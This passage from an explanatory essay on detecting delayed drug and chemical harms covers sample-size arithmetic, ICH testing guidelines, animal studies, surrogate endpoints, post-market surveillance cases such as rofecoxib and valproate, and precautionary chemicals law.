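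*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a conservative estimate of the risk can backfire. Suppose an old drug harms 1% of its users and a new one has harmed none of the 100 people who tried it. A doctor who treated the 3% upper bound as the new drug's risk would prescribe the old one, though the new one may well be safer. The paper recommends starting from what people already know, for example about similar drugs, and updating that with the trial's result. The answer then depends on the starting assumption. Even two standard assumptions for when nothing is known in advance give different expected risks for the new drug, about 1% and 0.5%.

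### Adding time

The rule of three covers only harm that appears while researchers are watching. Let p now be the lifetime risk from the exposure, and let F(t) be the share of all eventual cases that have appeared by time t. The probability that a given person falls ill by time t is pF(t), so the chance of seeing at least one case among n people is

1 − (1 − pF(t))ⁿ

The table applies this to a drug that eventually harms one user in 1,000.

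| Share of cases that have appeared, F(t) | Chance of seeing a case among 3,000 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 78% | 6,000 |
| 10% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

These figures are optimistic because they assume nobody drops out and doctors recognise every case. A single case also may not make anyone suspicious. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, researchers would need to follow about 6,300 people until all the cases had appeared.

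More subjects can in principle make up for less time, but a slow harm requires a very large number of them. Suppose an exposure causes cancer in one in 1,000 people, all the cases appear within 40 years, and the share that has appeared rises with the fourth power of time. After four years only one in 10,000 of those cases has appeared, and a trial would need 30 million people to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Running the same trial for eight years would improve the chance of seeing a case as much as enrolling sixteen times as many people. If a disease has a minimum latency, as mesothelioma seems to, a trial shorter than that latency can't detect it, however many people enroll.

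A huge trial would also injure many people and would differ little from putting the drug on sale. If 300,000 people took the drug in the table and the trial ended when 1% of the cases had appeared, researchers would see about three cases, and about 297 more would appear later.

The researchers also don't usually know F(t) for a new product. A clean trial of 3,000 people shows that pF(t) is probably below one in 1,000. To get a bound on the lifetime risk p, they would have to divide by F(t). If F(t) is 1%, the lifetime risk could be as high as 10%, and if F(t) is zero, the trial gives no bound. Likewise, in the earlier example of the AI-run water company, watching a thousand towns for 30 days would provide no evidence that the new pipe lining is safe if it takes 3,000 days to make anyone ill.

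If every trial lasted forty years, patients would wait decades for useful drugs, even though most drugs don't cause cancer forty years later.

### When the illness is already common

The assumption so far, that one case is enough to raise the alarm, is roughly true of a signature disease. But people who never take a drug also have heart attacks, so researchers have to compare the rates in users and non-users and show that the difference is too large to be due to chance.

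If 1% of people get a certain illness anyway and a drug gives it to one extra person in 1,000, the harm is hard to detect even in a trial with 10,000 people in each group. About 100 people in the untreated group will get the illness, but chance alone will often move that number up or down by ten, which is as many cases as the drug adds in the treated group.

The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

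n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)] / (p₁−p₀)²

where p₀ is the risk without the drug and p₁ the risk with it. The 7.85 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level. Because the difference in risk is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

Detecting one extra case of an illness per 1,000 people taking a drug requires about 163,000 people in each group if the background risk is 1%, and about 1.4 million if it is 10%. If the illness never occurred without the drug, 3,000 users would probably be enough to produce a case.

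In 2007 a pooled analysis of earlier trials found that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a base of about 36 per 10,000 patients. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) reports that a single trial would have needed about 30,000 people in each group to detect this increase. It also reports that companies had tested the typical new medicine for common diseases on 1,708 people before European approval. European regulators suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted its restrictions in 2013 after more reassuring evidence, so it is uncertain whether the drug raises the risk of a heart attack at all.

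A common illness is much easier to study if the effect is large. For infertility after exposure to DES before birth (33.3%, against 15.5% of unexposed women), the formula gives a required size of about 90 women in each group. Dieckmann's trial had roughly 400 exposed daughters, enough to reveal the infertility but not the rare cancer. Finding the infertility also required following the daughters until they tried to have children.

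### How many people do regulators require?

The main international standard for long-term medicines is E1, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on testing rules. It covers medicines taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. The numbers in the first two columns below come from *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the version published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The last column applies the rule of three.

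| People treated | Length of treatment | Highest risk compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,500 in total | any, including short | 0.2% |
| 300–600 | 6 months | 0.5–1% |
| 100 | 12 months | 3% |

The evidence therefore gets weaker as the period gets longer. If a million people took a drug for a year, a 3% risk would mean 30,000 serious injuries. E1 states that trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

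E1 justifies the small long-term groups by noting that most known side effects first appear within a few months. This reasoning is sound but limited, because trials that last a few months are bound to find mostly side effects that appear that early. The guideline does call for larger or longer studies if animal tests or similar drugs suggest a late harm, but this exception doesn't cover late harms that nobody already has reason to suspect.

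The guideline is more than thirty years old, but EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as current. Duijnhoven and colleagues proposed that companies follow 1,000 to 1,500 people for the longer periods. If 1,000 people went a year without a case of the harm, the upper bound on its rate would fall from 3% to 0.3%. This would improve detection of harms that appear within a year, but not of harms that take ten years to appear.

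In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis for medicines approved from 2011 to 2023. They report that, excluding medicines for rare diseases, the share of long-term medicines falling short of the recommended numbers rose from 20% to 46%. The increase is mostly due to how they counted medicines with missing figures. Of the 71 medicines that fell short, 57 had no usable figure for six-month treatment, and the earlier study had assumed that such medicines complied. Under that assumption, about 19% of the newer medicines fall short on the six-month standard, almost the same as before.

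Ingenol mebutate, a medicine in their data, shows how a harm can appear after a trial ends. European regulators approved the gel in 2012 for actinic keratosis, a skin condition. It had been tested on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2020 after research linked it to skin cancer. The length of the follow-up matters more than the short exposure, which Bouwman and colleagues blame, because three days of treatment could start a cancer that takes years to appear, just as a few months of asbestos work can cause mesothelioma.

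### What can animal tests add?

Animals let researchers observe a whole pregnancy or most of a lifetime without waiting decades. A two-year study of rats can reach the age at which slow cancers appear, so F(t) is much closer to 1. Researchers also use high doses to raise p, because the groups are small. If none of 50 rats gets a tumour, the risk at that dose could still be nearly 6%.

To test for birth defects, companies now usually dose pregnant animals of two species, typically rats and rabbits, while the embryos' organs are forming. This test would probably have caught thalidomide. In another standard study, they dose the mothers through pregnancy and nursing, then raise the offspring and mate them. That study could well have revealed that DES damages fertility, but it ends while the offspring are young adults, before most cancers would appear.

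The standard cancer tests are a two-year study, usually in rats, and a second study in mice. EMA's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022) now lets companies skip the rat study if other evidence makes it clear that the drug is likely, or unlikely, to cause cancer in people. This evidence includes what the drug acts on, whether it damages genes or disturbs hormones, and what six months of dosing did to rats' tissues. If the answer is uncertain, the two-year study is still recommended.

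Regulators first tested the idea on 45 drugs by predicting the result of each rat study before seeing it. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024) found that companies could have avoided about 27% of the studies, counting only those that the company and every regulator agreed would add nothing. But one drug that the company and at least one regulator had judged low-risk gave rats uterine cancer at doses not far above those for patients. The six-month study had shown enlarged uteruses, but nobody had recognised them as a warning.

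Regulators now know to look for that sign, so they are less likely to repeat the mistake, but the next drug might produce a different sign that nobody recognises. The case for skipping studies is still fairly good, because rats get some tumours through mechanisms that don't exist in people, and a false alarm can stop a useful drug. DES would not have been an easy candidate for a waiver, because it is a hormone. But even the full two-year study would have missed its most distinctive harm, because DES caused the vaginal cancers by exposure before birth, and dosing normally starts after the animals are weaned.

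The FDA wants to go further and make animal studies the exception within three to five years, according to its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025. The roadmap starts with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of immune proteins. If a one-month study and newer methods raise no concern, the usual six-month monkey test would shrink to three months. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on which antibodies could have a shorter test or none.

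The newer methods include computer models and "organ chips", small devices that keep human cells working together somewhat as they do in an organ. In one study a liver chip identified 87% of the drugs known to injure patients' livers. Tests on human cells can also reveal dangers that animal tests don't. An antibody called TGN1412 seemed safe in monkeys but caused a life-threatening immune reaction in human volunteers.

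The roadmap reports that over 90% of drugs that appear safe and effective in animals never win approval, mainly because they turn out to be unsafe or ineffective in people. This statistic is weaker evidence because it combines two kinds of failure, and a drug that doesn't work in people may still have had an accurate safety test. It also leaves out the drugs that companies abandoned after animal tests, so it misses any harmful drugs that those tests kept from people.

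The main worry for delayed harms is that a liver chip contains no embryo and does not age. A model could still predict a late harm if scientists understood the mechanism well enough to include it. The FDA plans to track how often new toxic effects are first discovered in people or after a drug goes on sale. This is the right thing to measure, but a rise in slow-developing cancers would take many years to appear in the data.

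### Surrogate endpoints

Another way to shorten a trial is to measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes early and predicts the outcome people care about. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure after eight weeks instead of counting strokes for five years. It also needs far fewer people, because blood pressure can change in every patient while only a few would have a stroke.

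A surrogate can mislead if it predicts the outcome without causing it, or if the drug also affects the outcome in some other way. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results on two drugs, encainide and flecainide, appeared in 1991. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and both drugs suppress the extra beats. Doctors were already prescribing such drugs, hoping to prevent deaths.

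The trial enrolled heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats had decreased on a drug, then randomly assigned them to continue that drug or take a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, but they would have appeared successful in a trial that measured only the surrogate, extra heartbeats.

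Surrogates can also stand in for harm, as stippled red blood cells did in the 1926 study of leaded petrol. Stippling was a decent guide to heavy exposure, but it couldn't show whether less lead would lower a child's intelligence. An early sign is useful only for the harm it predicts, so researchers need some idea of that harm before they can choose the sign. E1 suggests larger safety studies where a drug's benefit is inferred from a surrogate, which addresses part of the problem.

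### Why testing missed the five harms

Sample size was not the main obstacle in any of the five historical cases. Asbestos was the only one that nobody had to test before sale, so its row describes the later studies of workers.

| Product | Delay | Why testing missed the harm | Could a feasible test have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About eight months from dose to birth; about four years from launch to recognition | Wrong subjects: adult animals, not their offspring | Yes, within months, using pregnant rabbits |
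| DES | About 20 years to the first peak in cancers; infertility emerged in adulthood | Too short; also too few people for the rare cancer | Perhaps, by exposing animals before birth and keeping them into old age |
| Asbestos | 20–25 years for lung cancer; about 40 for mesothelioma | Too short for the cancers; wrong subjects, since studies left out insulation workers and people who had quit | Yes for asbestosis, by comparing death rates; perhaps for cancer, with lifetime animal studies |
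| Leaded petrol | Years of exposure in childhood; strong evidence 56 years after sales began | Wrong subjects (working men) and wrong measure (signs of poisoning); also too short | Possibly, by comparing the intelligence of children with more and less lead in their bodies |
| CFCs | Several years for the gas to reach the stratosphere; ozone hole reported 55 years after the first public demonstration | Missing pathway: nobody considered the upper atmosphere | Not in 1930; by 1974 chemists could predict the harm by calculation |

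## How well does surveillance after release find what testing missed?

Surveillance finds rare and distinctive harms fairly well, though often only after years, but it is much worse at finding a drug's contribution to a common illness such as a heart attack. A drug on sale may reach millions of people, many of whom take it for longer than any trial lasted, so even a harm that strikes one user in 100,000 will produce cases. Recognising those cases is harder. In a trial, researchers know who took the drug, examine everyone on a schedule and usually have a comparison group. After release, they may have none of these advantages.

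### Spontaneous reports

The cheapest and weakest method is to ask doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for this in 1964, in response to thalidomide. In the United States, drug reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until March 2026, when the agency replaced it with a single system for everything it regulates, from vaccines to pet food. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, which should help outside researchers but doesn't address side effects that go unreported.

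Most side effects go unreported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, whose median estimate was that 94% of adverse reactions never reached the authorities. Doctors don't reliably report even the worst ones. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin comes away in sheets. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, only 4% of which appeared in the national reporting system. It also describes an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported. Reporting rates vary too much to calculate the number of cases by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor.

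Reports can be useful even when most cases go unreported. Four per cent of 674 is about 27 reports, and if most of them had named the same new drug, someone would probably have noticed.

### Calculating a reporting odds ratio

Regulators search millions of reports using disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
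|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report concerns liver failure in the two rows:

(20 / 980) / (1,000 / 199,000) ≈ 4.1

The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/20 + 1/980 + 1/1,000 + 1/199,000), or about 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.4. A common rule is to investigate if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this drug would qualify for investigation.

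The result is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely, or how often users get it, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. Suppose doctors report 6% of cases, so 20 reports represent about 333 patients. With the same reporting odds ratio of 4.1, the risk would be one in 300 if 100,000 people took the drug and one in 30,000 if 10 million did.

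The ratio can also change without any change in patients' health. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 20 older cases of liver failure, the ratio rises to about 8.1. If 3,000 users report a mild rash instead, it falls to 1.0 and the signal disappears, though just as many people have liver failure. Under-reporting alone distorts the ratio less, because it cancels out if doctors report the same fraction of all adverse events.

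The FDA has to screen its reports regularly and post a list of potential signals every quarter. Its page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified* warns that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found that the drug causes the harm.

### Registries and linked records

A registry is meant to record every case of a disease, or every user of a product, in a defined group, so that researchers can calculate a rate. Brazil still uses thalidomide to treat a complication of leprosy, and Vianna, Lopez-Camelo and colleagues used a network of maternity hospitals there to count babies with the kinds of limb defect the drug causes (*Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, 2011). They found 1.92 per 10,000 births in 1982–1999 and 3.10 per 10,000 in 2000–2008, after Brazil had allowed thalidomide for more diseases.

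The increase is weaker evidence that thalidomide was injuring babies again than it looks, because some of the hospitals were specialist centres that received difficult pregnancies from elsewhere. Without them, the rate still rose from 1.59 to 2.18, but the two confidence intervals overlapped. The increase also couldn't be checked against the drug's use, because Brazil distributed about four million tablets a year and until 2010 had no information about exactly where they went. In one year the researchers looked closely at 16 babies with suspicious defects. Two resembled thalidomide cases, but both mothers said they hadn't taken the drug.

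To catch increases early, Vianna and colleagues kept a running total of how far the number of cases exceeded an expected level, and investigated when the total crossed a threshold. A low threshold catches a real increase sooner but produces more false alarms. Their settings allowed about one false alarm in 500 months, but detecting an increase of the size they were looking for took three to four years on average.

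Linked health records can do better because they show both what a patient took and what happened next. The FDA's Sentinel system, which began full operation in 2016, uses the records of American insurers and health-care organisations. The FDA sends each one a program to run on its own records, and each returns the totals, so patients' details don't leave the organisation.

Sentinel can test whether a signal from spontaneous reports reflects a real risk. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. An analysis by Sentinel's pilot programme found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more than new users of the older drug warfarin. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more readily because dabigatran was new. A later FDA study of older patients, which adjusted more fully for differences between the two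 groups, found fewer brain haemorrhages with dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut.

Doctors choose who gets which drug, though, so a drug's users may have been sicker than other people before they took it. Americans also change insurers, so a patient's records may end years before a slow-developing cancer appears. Insurers record diagnoses and prescriptions, but not outcomes such as how well a child reads.

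### Required studies

Regulators can also order a company to study its drug after approval. This can be the strongest of the four methods, because the study can be a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the FDA required at least one post-approval study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012.

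Many of the studies that the FDA requires after approval run late. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing* counted 1,636 open requirements on 30 September 2024, of which 489 (30%) were off schedule. Much of the delay was in studies of children. Of the 885 studies ordered because of a safety concern, 218 (about 25%) were off schedule. Some delays are understandable, since it is hard to recruit people for a trial of a drug they can already get from their doctor.

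Of 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 35% to its satisfaction by September 2024. Another 24% were behind schedule. The FDA had released companies from 20%, because the study was no longer feasible or useful or because the drug was no longer on the market. Most of the rest were still under way or awaiting the FDA's review.

The longer record is better. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that the FDA has closed 98% of the studies that were open in September 2007, but that figure includes studies that the FDA let companies drop. In the FDA's drug centre, which handled 1,553 of the studies, companies completed 1,119 and were allowed to drop 406, about a quarter.

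### How often do problems emerge, and how late?

In 2017, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues at Yale published the best-known count of safety problems found after drug approval. They followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reported that 71 later had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a safety announcement. The median delay after approval was 4.2 years. The Yale researchers had earlier found that most of the main trials behind approvals enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less.

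Only three of the 123 safety actions were withdrawals, so the study doesn't show that a third of new drugs are too dangerous to sell. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* lists the three as the arthritis drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm, which posed risks to the heart and circulation, and the psoriasis drug Raptiva, which could lead to a rare and fatal brain infection. But the study could count only harms that the FDA recognised, and its median follow-up was under twelve years, too short to reveal a cancer like the one DES caused.

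Problems turn up years after a drug's release if researchers keep looking. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study that estimated a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20% over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after launch.

Drugs that reach the market on early evidence seem to need safety actions sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This 69% can't fairly be compared with the Yale study's 32%, because most of the actions were ordinary additions to the label, which the Yale study didn't count. Only six of the drugs got a new boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

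*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers withdrawals worldwide, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The table shows the median delays.

| Interval | All drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
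| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Reporting would look somewhat faster for recent drugs even if surveillance had not improved, because the study includes only drugs that have been withdrawn. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the study only if somebody withdrew it within about eight years, whereas a drug from 1955 had more than fifty. The study therefore misses recent drugs with slow harms that nobody has withdrawn yet. Better surveillance may explain part of the faster reporting, though Onakpoya and colleagues think it probably explains most of it.

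In 71% of withdrawals, the best evidence beforehand was case reports or something of similar strength, so governments will sometimes act on a few cases without waiting for a trial. But a drug that causes a common illness attracts few such reports and may never be withdrawn, so the 71% figure doesn't show that case reports find most harms. Reliance on such evidence is also falling, from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of the 26 launched since 2000.

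### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was an arthritis painkiller that Merck designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, about 20 million Americans had taken it.

Case reports were nearly useless for detecting rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. In the trial that led to the drug's withdrawal, heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 people per year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. A family doctor with 50 patients on the drug for a year would expect 0.75 events, compared with 0.39 if they were taking a placebo. She would probably see one or none in either case. If a 68-year-old with arthritis did have a heart attack, his age would seem enough to explain it.

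Randomised trials revealed the harm, although the two most important ones were run for other purposes. VIGOR, published in 2000, tested whether rofecoxib damaged the stomach less than naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the rofecoxib group and 0.1% of the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, much as low-dose aspirin does. VIGOR couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin prevents.

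FDA staff wrote two reports on the problem in February 2001. Coca and colleagues recount that outside scientists urged the agency to ask for more safety trials, but the FDA only had Merck add precautions to the label. The *Wall Street Journal* later revealed emails showing that some Merck executives had known about the risk.

The APPROVe trial settled the question. It gave 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Merck hoped to show that the drug prevented new polyps, but 46 people on rofecoxib had a clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The published paper reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but a correction in 2006 withdrew that claim. The harm from rofecoxib may therefore have had a short latency, even though it took five years to recognise.

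Rofecoxib's heart risk might have been recognised sooner. Peter Jüni and colleagues later pooled the existing trials and concluded that by the end of 2000 they already showed more than double the risk of a heart attack, though Merck's own pooled analysis in 2001 had found no excess over placebo. Linked health records could also have helped. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues found more serious heart disease among users of rofecoxib than among users of a similar drug, celecoxib, in the records of a Californian health-care provider, but they presented the result only weeks before rofecoxib was withdrawn. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the risks from trials to everyone who took the drug.

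### What does surveillance need in order to work?

Surveillance after release depends on someone noticing the harm. This is easy with a signature disease, such as the cancer DES caused, but researchers have to look deliberately for a subtle harm or an increase in a common illness.

They also need to know who was exposed, which was the weak point in Brazil, and to compare those people with others. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed studies that Korean law required, and none of them had a comparison group. In one, 40% of patients had an adverse event and 7.5% had a serious one, but nobody can tell from those numbers how many would have fallen ill anyway.

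Finding a harm achieves little unless somebody can act on it. When the evidence against rofecoxib was accumulating, the FDA could require studies after approval only in a few situations, such as approvals based on early evidence. In 2007, three years after rofecoxib was withdrawn, Congress gave the agency the power to order studies of serious safety risks. Governments were better able to respond to the illegal CFC-11 emissions, because they already had a treaty in place when air monitoring revealed them.

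Surveillance also has to detect the harm before exposure spreads, which is hardest when latency is long. Suppose a million new people start taking a drug every year and it causes cancer after twenty years. Even if doctors recognised the first typical case immediately, twenty million people would already have taken it.

### Valproate in pregnancy

Valproate, an effective epilepsy drug that went on sale in France in 1967, is a good test of these conditions because it harms children exposed in the womb in two very different ways. It causes malformations, including spina bifida in about 1–2% of exposed babies. It also lowers intelligence and makes autism more likely.

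| | Spina bifida | Lower intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can a doctor notice it? | Yes, usually at birth | Often not in a single child, and only years later |
| Who knew about the exposure? | A birth defects registry in Lyon recorded the mothers' medicines | The mother's doctor, but rarely the child's school |
| Comparison group | Babies with other malformations | Children whose mothers took other epilepsy drugs |
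| Strong evidence | 1982, 15 years after launch | 2009, 42 years after launch |

The registry in Lyon met the first three conditions for spina bifida and found the link with a modest number of cases. For intelligence, doctors had published worrying case reports since the 1980s, but these couldn't separate the drug's effect from that of the mother's epilepsy or family background. An American and British study eventually separated much of the drug's effect from these other factors by enrolling pregnant women who were taking one of four epilepsy drugs and testing their children. At age six, the children exposed to valproate had an average IQ of 97, compared with 105 to 108 for the other three drugs. The study did not assign the drugs at random, but children exposed to higher doses of valproate tended to have lower scores, which makes the drug the most likely explanation.

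Researchers could have done this study with 1970s technology, by enrolling the same kind of women then and giving their children ordinary intelligence tests six years later. European regulators had the power to restrict valproate throughout this period, but they did not tighten the rules substantially until 2014. In 2018 they barred its use in women who could become pregnant unless the women followed a pregnancy prevention programme. They did not withdraw it, because for some patients no other drug controls the seizures.

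## What do precautionary rules prevent, and what do they cost?

A precautionary rule, which applies before harm is proven, could have kept most pregnant women off valproate long before there was strong evidence that it lowers children's intelligence. But a complete ban would have left some women with uncontrolled seizures.

Precaution is sometimes only a minor inconvenience. In 1854 the London physician John Snow recommended removing the handle from a water pump in Broad Street, because virtually all of the 83 people who had just died of cholera nearby had used it. Most medical experts blamed bad air, and thirty years passed before Robert Koch announced that he had found the cholera bacterium. The European Environment Agency treats Snow's recommendation as an early case of precaution. It was an easy case because, if Snow had been wrong, people would have had to fetch their water from somewhere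 else for a while. The decision is harder when the product is useful and the suspected harm is decades away.

### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. The principle does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify action or which measures are worth their cost.

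In 1998 a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Statement. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity, whereas Robert Kehoe had put it on the critics of leaded petrol.

*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) ranks precaution as weak, moderate or strong. Under weak precaution, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Under moderate precaution, it justifies action if the threat is serious enough. Under strong precaution, it justifies forbidding an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. Drug approval works roughly like strong precaution, since nobody may sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence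 for it.

### How the principle becomes law

The precautionary principle took shape in Germany in the 1970s, when officials were trying to save dying forests without being sure what was killing them. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a basis of European environmental policy but did not define it. In 2000 the European Commission issued guidance that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and be reviewed as evidence improves. Legislators apply the principle by deciding who has to supply evidence and what happens while it is missing. Courts settle disputes over whether a restriction had enough evidence behind it.

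Garnett and Parsons examined how strongly fifteen European laws, regulatory decisions and court judgments applied the precautionary principle. They rated three of the eight laws strong, three moderate and two weak. The regulatory decisions and court judgments were more consistent, with five of the seven rated weak. For example, the European Court of Justice ruled against Dutch restrictions on adding vitamins to food because the Netherlands had not shown a real threat to health. But it upheld a ban on British beef exports during the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis, when there was no direct evidence that the disease had spread to people. All the court cases were disputes between a member state and the Commission, and several concerned barriers to trade. The judgments may therefore reflect European judges' dislike of trade barriers as much as their interpretation of the principle.

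Whether the United States or the European Union is more precautionary depends on the subject, although the United States has a reputation for being less so. It banned DES as a growth promoter for beef cattle in the 1970s, well before the European Union did in 1987. Garnett and Parsons cite a comparison of 100 risks in which neither was consistently more precautionary.

### American and European chemicals law

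The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 left about 62,000 existing industrial chemicals in use without requiring anyone to test them. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but did not have to run any tests first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety data.

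The EPA could order tests, but usually only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. Before 2016 it restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and a court struck down most of its asbestos ban.

Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on the risk from a new chemical before anyone can sell it, and it can order tests more easily. It must also evaluate existing chemicals, working on at least 20 high-priority ones at a time and taking about three years for each. At that minimum pace, evaluating 62,000 chemicals would take more than 9,000 years. Many of them are no longer in use and many are probably harmless, so it matters a lot which ones the EPA evaluates first.

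The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply safety data. They must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that doesn't supply the data cannot sell the substance. The regulation covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and the last deadline for registering the old ones was in 2018.

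Requiring data helps only with harms that the tests can find. Even above 1,000 tonnes, REACH requires a cancer study only under certain conditions, such as widespread exposure combined with warning signs in shorter tests.

### Restricting chemicals because they last

The EU can also act against a substance that nobody has shown to cause disease. Annex XIII of REACH has one standard for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and a stricter one for substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative. The stricter standard doesn't require evidence of toxicity.

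| Measure | Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | Very persistent and very bioaccumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in fresh water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in freshwater sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
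| Bioconcentration factor | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
| Evidence of toxicity | necessary | unnecessary |

A chemical counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-life limits. The bioconcentration factor is the chemical's concentration in a fish or other aquatic animal divided by its concentration in the water. With a factor of 5,000, a fish in water containing one microgram of the chemical per litre would end up with about five milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

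If a substance meets either standard, the EU can list it as a "substance of very high concern" without banning it, and may then add it to a second list of substances that companies can use only with permission.

Persistence matters because it determines how far a chemical builds up. If companies release the same amount every year, the quantity in the environment eventually levels off at

yearly release × half-life in years / ln 2

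If a chemical with a half-life of 60 days is released at a constant rate, the amount in the environment levels off at about a quarter of one year's release. For a chemical with a half-life of 100 years, it levels off at about 144 years' worth, and half of that would still be there a century after a ban. Anyone who discovered that the second chemical was harmful could do little about it in their lifetime.

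The criteria are still fairly narrow. They would not have covered asbestos, which is inorganic. They would also have missed CFCs, which don't build up much in fish. CFCs do their damage in the air, and Annex XIII sets no half-life threshold for air.

### Regrettable substitution

When a government restricts one product, people use more of another, which may have its own problems. The replacements for CFCs are a mild example, and those for lead in petrol and bisphenol A are two more.

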